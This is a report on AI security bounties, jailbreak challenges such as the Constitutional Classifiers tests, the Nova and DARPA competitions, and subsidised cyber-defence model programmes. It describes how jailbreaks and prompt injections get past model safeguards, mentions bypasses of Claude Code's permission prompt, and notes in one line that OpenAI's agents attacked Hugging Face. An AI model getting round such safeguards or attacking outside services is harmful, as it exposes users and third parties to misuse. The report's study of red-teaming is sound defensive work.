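The rules affect a researcher's income a good deal. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays a single bounty for flaws with the same underlying cause. OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's standard severity scale but can change a rating at its discretion. It also requires researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days.

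This procedure suits the login flaw well because the flaw can be exploited every time, most engineers would agree that it is serious, and changing the code fixes it.

### Why a model's behaviour fits a bounty badly

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other model safety issues from its security bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". One difficulty is that a model can respond differently to the same input. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March, which accepted prompt injection by third parties only if the attack worked at least 50% of the time.

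A threshold like this makes reports easier to check, but it doesn't track danger very closely. An injection that works 10% of the time fails OpenAI's test. Yet an attacker can send many emails, and if each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts. With a 10% success rate and 20 emails, the attacker has an 88% chance of getting through. Reviewers can also be unlucky. If an attack works exactly half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, it will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of such tests.

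Researchers and companies find it harder to agree on the severity of a jailbreak than of a login flaw, as a dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model showed in June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating one. The US government banned the model for two weeks under export controls. Anthropic called the finding an edge case because many less capable models could spot the same flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic had an interest in a low severity rating, but comparing the model with what attackers can already use is a sensible test.

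Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, noting that the industry had no agreed one. According to Quartz (2026), it would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak's score can change over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, described by IT Brief New Zealand, help with finding a particular flaw would have been a major gain for attackers before the flaw became public, but adds nothing now that ordinary scanners can find the flaw. A bounty based on this scale could therefore pay very different amounts for the same technique a few months apart.

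Fixing the reported example may also leave many variants open. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Even in the ordinary software around a model, individual reports can be a poor guide to what needs fixing. Anthropic received reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, and decided to look for a more general fix. It warned researchers that it would probably close further reports as duplicates if that work would cover them.

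### What the companies pay for

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. On November 2, 2026, it announced a fourfold increase in payments for critical findings but did not give the exact amounts, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

OpenAI's bug bounty amounts are now public, and a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Rewards for medium, high and critical findings rose fourfold on average, measured at the midpoint of each reward range. The base reward for an "exceptional" critical finding is still at most $100,000, so the increase in the maximum payout comes entirely from bonuses.

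OpenAI calculates the final sum by multiplication. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for loyal participants. OpenAI's example of $171,925 implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15:

*$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925*

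In another example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account in one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Applying the same three multipliers to $30,000 gives that figure, so the base reward has grown about 4.6 times. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI gave the $171,925 figure as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone.

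OpenAI's actual payments appear much more modest than its $100,000 maximum. It had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and 409 vulnerabilities a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Shortly afterwards, DIGIT found 417 rewarded flaws on Bugcrowd and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. If that average had applied to all 417, the total would be about $246,000, though a few large awards in earlier months could make the true figure much higher. The new rates should raise the average, but the count and the old average are better evidence of past spending than the maximum.

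OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. It covers prompt injection, agents that take harmful actions, and ways to bypass OpenAI's account controls. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported that OpenAI requires clear steps for fixing the problem and won't pay for suggestions for general improvements. This condition keeps the programme close to an ordinary bounty and favours flaws in a particular product over the general weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

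OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through a private programme on biological risks. In July 2026, it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A universal jailbreak works across many harmful questions, whereas most jailbreaks depend on the wording of one request. For the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to get answers to all five of its test questions with a single prompt (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Using fixed questions lets reviewers check whether a submission meets the requirement.

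Anthropic's security bounty similarly covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so it is unclear whether an injection that misused one of Claude's tools would count as a flaw in the code or an issue with the model's responses. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks under a separate programme that researchers apply to join, and it launched another HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 dispute.

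Under the AI bounty rules Google published in October 2025, a prompt injection can qualify if it makes a product take a harmful action or leak somebody's data. Jailbreaks don't qualify, nor do injections that only change what the model writes. Microsoft similarly requires prompt injections against its Copilot assistants to affect somebody other than the attacker. Meta has invited reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Apple pays for breaches of Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle the more demanding requests from its AI features, but not for strange answers from the model. The best-paid findings involve running unauthorised code on those servers.

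| Company | AI findings that qualify | Highest advertised award | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in products; third-party prompt injection; universal jailbreaks on biology, by application | $100,000 for a product flaw before bonuses; $7,500 for a safety issue; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | 409 product flaws rewarded by March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code; universal jailbreaks on biology, by application | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid in a public jailbreak challenge in 2025 |
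| Google | Harmful actions, data leaks and model theft in AI products | $30,000 with bonuses (2025) | More than $430,000 for AI findings between 2023 and October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Flaws in AI products, including prompt injection that harms another user | $30,000 (2025) | $17 million across all products in the year to June 2025 |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in language models | $300,000 across the whole programme | More than $25 million across all products from 2011 to 2025 |
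| Apple | Breaches of Private Cloud Compute | $1 million | More than $35 million across all products from 2020 to 2025 |

The largest bounty totals are a poor guide to spending on AI flaws. Google paid a record $17.1 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Пользователи сами виноваты* (2026), but that covers Android, Chrome and everything else in its bounties. The $430,000 Google paid for AI findings over about two years is a much better guide to what it pays for flaws in AI products, although it also includes flaws in the conventional software around a model.

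### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from its bounties on Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates thousands of example conversations from this list, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is produced and can stop it partway through. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples, which is quicker than retraining the main model.

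In August 2024, Anthropic began a bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2024). Anthropic later reported that 183 active participants had spent, by its estimate, more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. The top award required detailed answers to ten forbidden questions using one technique, and no participant achieved this.

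The prototype survived the bounty, but it was expensive to run and refused many harmless requests. Refusing more requests makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the result was weaker evidence of a useful defense. Anthropic therefore revised the classifiers and tested them on 10,000 model-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but computing costs rose by 23.7%.

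In February 2025 Anthropic opened the revised system to the public for a week, with eight questions to get through. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of effort. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The earlier group's failure therefore did not show that a universal jailbreak was impossible, especially since the public was attacking a version that refused less. But the defence held for several days against many people with a cash incentive, which is more informative than a test by the company's own staff alone.

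Anthropic continued to test new versions this way, offering up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased update (Anthropic, 2025). The current offer is up to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). It covers a set of biological questions that Anthropic shows only to accepted participants, and reviewers pay more for more detailed and accurate answers. Participants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest one.

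In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor design that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it, because an answer can look harmless out of context. To save money, a small detector first checks the main model's internal activity, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Anthropic reported that the system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak. All these figures are Anthropic's own, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

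### Competitions

In a competition, unlike a standing bounty, everyone works on the same task under the same deadline, which makes the results comparable. In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, ten university teams worked on the security of AI programming assistants. Amazon gave each team $250,000 in sponsorship, plus credits for its cloud service, before awarding any prizes.

Five teams defended models and five attacked them. The defenders all started from the same Amazon model, which has eight billion parameters and specialises in writing code. They tried to stop it from producing malicious or insecure programs. The attackers built automated systems that conversed with the defended models to find weaknesses. Amazon also scored the defenders on how useful their models remained, so they could not win by refusing every difficult request. The teams met in several tournaments, which let both sides adapt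 to each other.

After the final in June 2025, a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defenders' prize and one from Purdue University won the attackers' prize, each worth $250,000. The runners-up, from the Czech Technical University in Prague and NOVA University Lisbon, received $100,000 each. Amazon committed $2.5 million in sponsorship and $700,000 in prizes, so more than three-quarters of the money did not depend on the result. The rankings show which methods did best against the other entrants, but a defence that beat five university teams might do worse against attackers with more time.

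The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025, belongs in the category of AI for cyber defence. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The prize money was $29.5 million in public funds: $7 million for seven small businesses to develop their entries, $14 million for the seven semi-final winners and $8.5 million for the final. Companies contributed expertise and credits. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team. A tally of company funding should include those credits at list price and exclude the prize money.

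DARPA planted 70 flaws in the software for the final. Together, the seven systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. These 18 are better evidence that the systems are useful outside a contest, but nobody knows how many others the systems missed, so the organisers can calculate a success rate only for the planted flaws.

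Each task cost about $152 on average. This covers running the finished systems but not salaries or the two years of development. It is a reasonable guide to what another scan might cost, but the cost per flaw would be far higher if the prizes were included.

### Does paying for results buy more security?

The main argument for bounties is their low price, as Anthropic's public challenge illustrates. Anthropic paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours of testing, about two years of full-time work for one person. That is less than $15 an hour, far below what a security consultant would charge. The same money would have paid for about one and a half of OpenAI's early grants, if OpenAI had divided its original fund evenly.

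The competition cost little because 335 of the 339 participants got no share of the $55,000. A standing bounty can be even harsher, since a researcher who finds a real flaw may lose the reward to someone who reported it a day earlier. People who can't risk working unpaid will look for other work, and the company loses their skills.

Supporters of bounties can reply that participation is voluntary and that participants gain experience and a reputation. OpenAI's loyalty bonuses give regular contributors a reason to return, but don't pay them for a month in which they find nothing. A better answer is to fund teams before the contest, as Amazon and DARPA did. They paid teams to prepare and then paid the best ones more, which kept some of the incentive to win while giving the losing teams some money. However, such contests are partly grants and lose some of the price advantage.

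Companies also pay for failed searches when their staff check invalid reports. If checking a report takes an hour and costs $100, a company spends $1,000 on checking for each real flaw when one report in ten is valid, and $10,000 when one in a hundred is. The higher figure can easily exceed the reward.

AI has made this problem worse, since a language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes receiving 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023, and reports three times as long. On October 1, 2026, Google's open-source bounty stopped accepting reports of product flaws after a surge of invalid, automated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had warned of the surge in March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too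 many reports*). It still accepts reports about the open-source supply chain and promises an update on the rest in early 2027. The open-source project cURL had closed its bounty in January for much the same reason, and Intel ended cash rewards in September.

Companies have responded by asking for more proof and paying more for harder work. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified AI-written reports. OpenAI pays a quality bonus to researchers who supply a reliable demonstration. Google shifted its Android and Chrome bounties towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find, offering up to $1.5 million for the most difficult attack on its Pixel phones (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, 2026). Five months later, it quadrupled the base rewards for memory-safety flaws in Chrome, partly reversing earlier cuts (Kovacs,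 *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, 2026).

Researchers also take a legal risk. Many countries prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and a careful tester can look like an intruder. A company can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. OpenAI authorises testing that complies with its policy, and also protects research on model safety, though it doesn't normally pay for those findings. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research.

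These promises leave several gaps. Anthropic decides for itself whether someone acted in good faith. No company can promise that prosecutors won't bring charges, or give permission on behalf of another business whose service an AI agent uses. OpenAI requires people who test its agents' connections to outside tools to obey the terms of those services as well. Anthropic excludes residents of countries under US sanctions, so some skilled researchers cannot qualify. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies protect good-faith testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and let independent reviewers help decide who qualifies. That would help most when a finding embarrasses the company.

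Confidentiality limits what others learn from a bounty. OpenAI's biology programme and Anthropic's jailbreak programme both require non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is reasonable when a report contains a working method for extracting dangerous information, but it prevents other developers from studying the weakness. Google is making its main bounty more open. It will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can remain anonymous and suggest edits before publication.

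Bug bounties pay for reports of flaws, so they would not have funded long-term work on a new defence such as the Berkeley group's StruQ. OpenAI may reward academic research on model safety, but only "in some very limited cases". A prize for a new defence could help, as the Nova AI Challenge shows, but only if the organisers can define success and judge it by a deadline. A bounty becomes useful once there is a defence to attack. Anthropic's staff, for example, built Constitutional Classifiers before the company invited outsiders to test them.

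## Subsidised model access for cyber defenders

AI fills bounty inboxes with false reports, but it can also find serious flaws that people have missed for decades. AI companies restrict access to the models that are best at finding these flaws and subsidise their use by selected defenders. These programmes have a much larger headline value than the grants and bounties. OpenAI's largest is worth $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million in credits it promised through its grant programme in February 2026. Most of the support consists of credits, and most of it goes to AI for cyber defence.

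### One skill with two uses

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found, among other flaws, a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

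Attackers and defenders start with almost the same work. Both read the code, suspect a weakness and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender runs the exploit on a test machine to prove the flaw is real, and again after the repair to check that it no longer works, while the attacker runs it on somebody else's machine. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). A model that refused to write exploits would be safer, but much less useful to him.

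A request for an exploit rarely shows what the user will do with it, so the companies check the user as well as the request. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, including some developers who were less careful about who used them. If so, restricting Mythos Preview could only delay attackers, and defenders had to repair their systems in the meantime. Many defenders could not afford to, which is the companies' main reason for subsidising access.

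### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Mythos Preview, which they could use to examine their own code and open-source projects.

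Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the project, along with much smaller cash donations to open-source groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, IDM reported, because anyone who broke into a partner's account would get the same abilities.

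Cyber Security News put the total at about 200 organisations and still gave $100 million as the maximum in credits. If that maximum did not rise, the average available to each participant fell from about $2 million at launch to $500,000. Shares probably varied widely, because a company the size of Microsoft has far more code to check than a small software foundation. Anthropic's launch page does not give the amount participants have used.

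Anthropic has since offered credits to defenders with less money. In June it promised up to $15 million in Claude credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US, with smaller governments able to apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. In August it set up the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure security, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). If the three offers don't overlap, they are worth at most $150 million at list price.

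### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic's public models have classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking, but they sometimes block legitimate security work too. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes these classifiers for people whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers. All three include the same models, including recent versions of Mythos, but the classifiers permit more at each successive tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

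| Tier | Who qualifies | What the tier permits | Users and target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bounty hunters and independent researchers | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit for organisations; two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is authorised attack; organisations only | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and writing exploits | Up to 75; two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
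| Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, with permission, and research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25; no target |

An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence of their skill and standing, which for a testing firm could be a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government, and applicants must list the work they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most infrastructure operators. Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access.

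The program permits use of the models but does not fund it. Free accounts do not qualify, and a volunteer maintainer on Claude's Pro plan has to buy extra usage to run a Mythos model. Meeting the security conditions also takes resources. From December 15, 2026, organisations with Defense Access must use login methods that a fake website cannot capture, and can no longer rely on long-lived API keys (the passwords that programs use). A bank probably meets these requirements already, but a town's water department may not.

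By default, Anthropic also keeps participants' data to check for misuse. This is a reasonable precaution with such models, but the data may include details of unfixed flaws. Some organisations have an exemption for use on their own systems.

Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for customers. A security firm with this separate approval can run the model for a utility and deliver the results, but the utility's staff are not allowed to query the model themselves. Small organisations that can pay such a firm can therefore benefit from a restricted model without going through the checks.

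The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic launched on October 8, also works through suppliers. Anthropic provides models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that protect *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners: four consultancies (Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen Hamilton), five security firms (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Insane Cyber) and two makers of industrial equipment (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation). The partners are to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems.

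Working through suppliers makes sense because a small utility often has neither the source code for its control software nor the staff to repair it. Sabin reported that Anthropic did not specify whether the partners would get free access or who would pay for the computing, so the program's value as a subsidy can't yet be estimated.

Anthropic wanted to start with a small group to learn which methods are practical, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). The company had also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. Water plants are difficult to patch because operators cannot easily shut them down, and a faulty patch could interrupt the supply.

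### OpenAI's Daybreak and its $1 billion

OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its programme for verified defenders, in May 2026 and later split it into two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Daybreak Blue gives access to OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations a model trained specifically for cybersecurity, which can develop exploits and test how an attacker might combine several flaws. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces across the two tiers.

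On September 3, OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, the $1 billion commitment. It gives priority to organisations that run essential services or have few resources for security:

- water and wastewater systems, and operators of the electricity grid
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers

OpenAI aims for recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027, which is about $5.5 million per day. If each recipient used $50,000, the programme would need 20,000 recipients, ten times the number of organisations and workspaces that Daybreak had approved when it began. A few very large users could make up the total more easily, but they are less likely to be the small utilities OpenAI wants to reach first.

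OpenAI describes its $1 billion commitment in one place as covering subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as entirely subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* interprets the whole sum as credit for OpenAI's own products. If the sum includes training and support, less is left for credits. "Subsidised" could also mean discounted instead of free, and OpenAI does not explain whether it would count the full price of discounted use towards the $1 billion or only the discount. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee funding or access.

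OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of US public bodies about attackers and helps them during incidents. Its members include utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders Daybreak access, training and practical help so that they can confirm findings, decide which matter most and organise repairs. OpenAI hopes to develop a method that MS-ISAC's other members can copy.

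OpenAI's earlier offer of up to $1 million in credits, made after the attacks on US water systems, is the closest thing to a trial of the larger programme. OpenAI reports that the water kept running while teams made their repairs, but it does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

### The December offer with AWS

On December 1, 2026, OpenAI announced up to $25 million in credits for AWS customers that provide essential services. Each eligible customer can get $50,000 to spend on qualifying Daybreak models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, so the full amount would cover 500 customers. The credits expire on March 31, 2027, four months after the announcement. According to AWS, customers also need to enrol in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for checking users, to use Daybreak Red.

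It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether the $25 million is part of the $1 billion. Both are for the same kind of recipients and products, and the $25 million in credits expires within a month of the six-month target, which suggests that it is. But OpenAI presented the credits as part of its partnership with AWS and did not mention Frontline Defenders. The cautious choice is to leave them out of the total, since adding them could count the same money twice and would make a difference of only 2.5%.

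There is no public evidence of how much of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment defenders have used. At a steady pace, they would have used about $500 million by the December announcement, which came halfway through the six months, but OpenAI did not report a figure.

### What $50,000 in credits buys

The number of tokens a customer can buy depends on the model. AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6 Cyber at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens on the cheaper of two routing options. AWS customers can also use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, whose price may differ.

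Suppose a utility uses GPT-5.6 Cyber to investigate its software one component at a time. For each component, the model reads two million tokens, mostly by going back over the same code, and writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, tests and reports. (These quantities are invented, and real investigations vary enormously.) The cost is

*2 × $12.50 + 0.1 × $75 = $32.50*

so $50,000 pays for about 1,540 investigations. The utility can save money by storing text that the model needs repeatedly. Storing it costs $15.625 per million tokens, but each rereading costs only $1.25. If the model stores 400,000 tokens and gets the other 1.6 million by rereading them, the cost falls to $15.75 and the credits pay for about 3,170 investigations. A Blue model would probably stretch them further. AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI Daybreak Blue* charges about a third as much for rereading stored text with GPT-5.6 Sol,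 when both models use the dearer routing option.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the average task cost about $152. At that rate, $50,000 would pay for about 330 tasks, enough for a small security team to do a lot of searching for vulnerabilities.

The credits do not cover the staff time needed to deal with the results. If one in ten of the 1,540 investigations produces a plausible report, the utility has about 150 reports to check. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs eight hours to confirm each flaw, repair it and test the repair, the total is 1,200 hours and $120,000, more than twice the value of the credits. The work would take one engineer 30 weeks, but the credits last for 17.

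More accurate models would still leave defenders with work to do, because a real flaw needs a repair, while a false report wastes an hour or two. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner for open-source software and judged only one invalid, Help Net Security reported. Another 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings. Anthropic has far more resources than a utility, but it has also struggled to keep up. Its models found more than 29,000 possible flaws over six months, and it had been able to check only about 6,000 of them by hand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

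A utility might reasonably prefer $50,000 in cash to subsidised model access, because it could use the money to hire an engineer for a few months, replace an obsolete machine, or pay a supplier to fix known flaws.

### The case that this is customer acquisition

A free trial also gives people a product for a limited time in the hope that they will pay for it later. A critic of the access programmes could argue that they work the same way:

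1. The companies pay in their own products, which recipients cannot exchange for a rival's model or an employee's salary.
2. Supplying the product costs a company less than the value it advertises.
3. Security work never ends, so a team that finds the model useful will want to keep it when the credits run out.
4. By then the team will have built its tools and habits around that model, which makes switching expensive.
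5. The companies do not require recipients to study a research question or publish anything.

The critic concludes that the programmes belong in the sales budget and should not count as research funding.

The companies' own descriptions support much of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. The claim about cost is probably true but unproven. OpenAI may have to pay Amazon to run the models for the AWS offer, which would make those credits cost OpenAI more than credits on its own service.

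The companies also seem to hope for later sales. Anthropic set the price for Glasswing participants on the day it announced their free credits. OpenAI described its AWS credits as a way to help teams "get started" and announced them alongside a programme to help large companies adopt AI. *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic's sales page for its paid scanning product, Claude Security, features Glasswing and research by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. OpenAI invites security firms to build its models into their products, which could bring it revenue from customers who never deal with it directly (OpenAI).

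The companies would need to publish the share of recipients who go on to pay, and how much they spend, before anyone could compare these programmes with an ordinary free trial. Switching to a different model may be easier than the critic expects, because much of a security team's work is running tests and reviewing patches, and the team could keep those procedures after the switch.

The argument is stronger for Glasswing than for Frontline Defenders. Glasswing's launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world, which could have paid for the model, and three of them sell access to it through their own cloud services. A small water utility with no security budget is a poor sales prospect, but state governments and regional banks are better ones, and OpenAI could also profit from the utilities if governments later paid for their access.

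Companies may also have reasons to give that don't depend on winning customers. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* doubts that free scanning is pure altruism, because Google and Anthropic themselves rely on open-source code. Repairing that code protects them and everyone else who uses it, including people who never buy a Claude subscription.

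The evidence that the programmes are not research funding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are meant to win customers. On its application form, OpenAI asks what an organisation protects and how credits could help it find and fix flaws. It does not ask for a hypothesis, or for the plan to share results that it wanted from grant applicants in 2023. A programme without these requirements can still prevent a serious attack, but it should be judged as a service to defenders.

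Defenders have reason to worry about depending on subsidised models, whatever the companies intend. Cyber Security News reported that on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners while it worked with the US government to restore them. Organisations that had come to rely on the models lost them without warning. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access to the Cyber Verification Program at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company needs this power to stop misuse, but a utility would be unwise to rely solely on one company's model to find security flaws.

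### The companies' case for moving quickly

OpenAI argued for urgency in an open letter on August 27, 2026. More than 100 companies and other organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The number later passed 150, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* lists Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, among the signatories.

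In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories predict that attacks using AI will become far more common and sophisticated within months. They also argue that AI lets defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Old software contains many flaws, and attackers' models cannot find the ones that defenders have already fixed, so $50,000 in credits now could be worth more than the same amount in two years.

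This is also the best defence of paying in credits. A cash grant would not let defenders buy a model that its developer refuses to sell, and a university grant might take a year to produce a method that a utility could use. If the danger is only months away, giving defenders an existing tool is faster. But the argument also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

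The signatories asked AI companies to provide access, training, practical help and "significant funding", and asked governments to pay for cyber defence at essential services that lack money or staff. Many signatories sell security products or AI models, so they would gain if governments followed this advice. AI companies also help create the danger by developing models that can write exploits. OpenAI announced its $1 billion on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

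The prediction could still be right despite the signatories' self-interest. They recommend using cheaper models for most scanning and the strongest ones only for the hardest problems, which would reduce spending on the most expensive AI. Much of their other advice is ordinary security work that credits cannot pay for, such as limiting what each user and program can do, replacing outdated systems and finding other protections where a patch would interrupt a service.

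### What the programmes publish

Most of the work these programmes support is private. A bank that finds a security flaw in its payment system will want to fix it quietly, and publishing the details too early would help attackers. Glasswing's partners agreed to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", which does not oblige them to publish anything.

In April, Anthropic's own researchers described how Mythos Preview had found and exploited several flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many other flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a written description of the flaw. Outsiders cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, they can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the description in April. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on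 what it had learned and, where it could disclose them, the flaws that participants had fixed.

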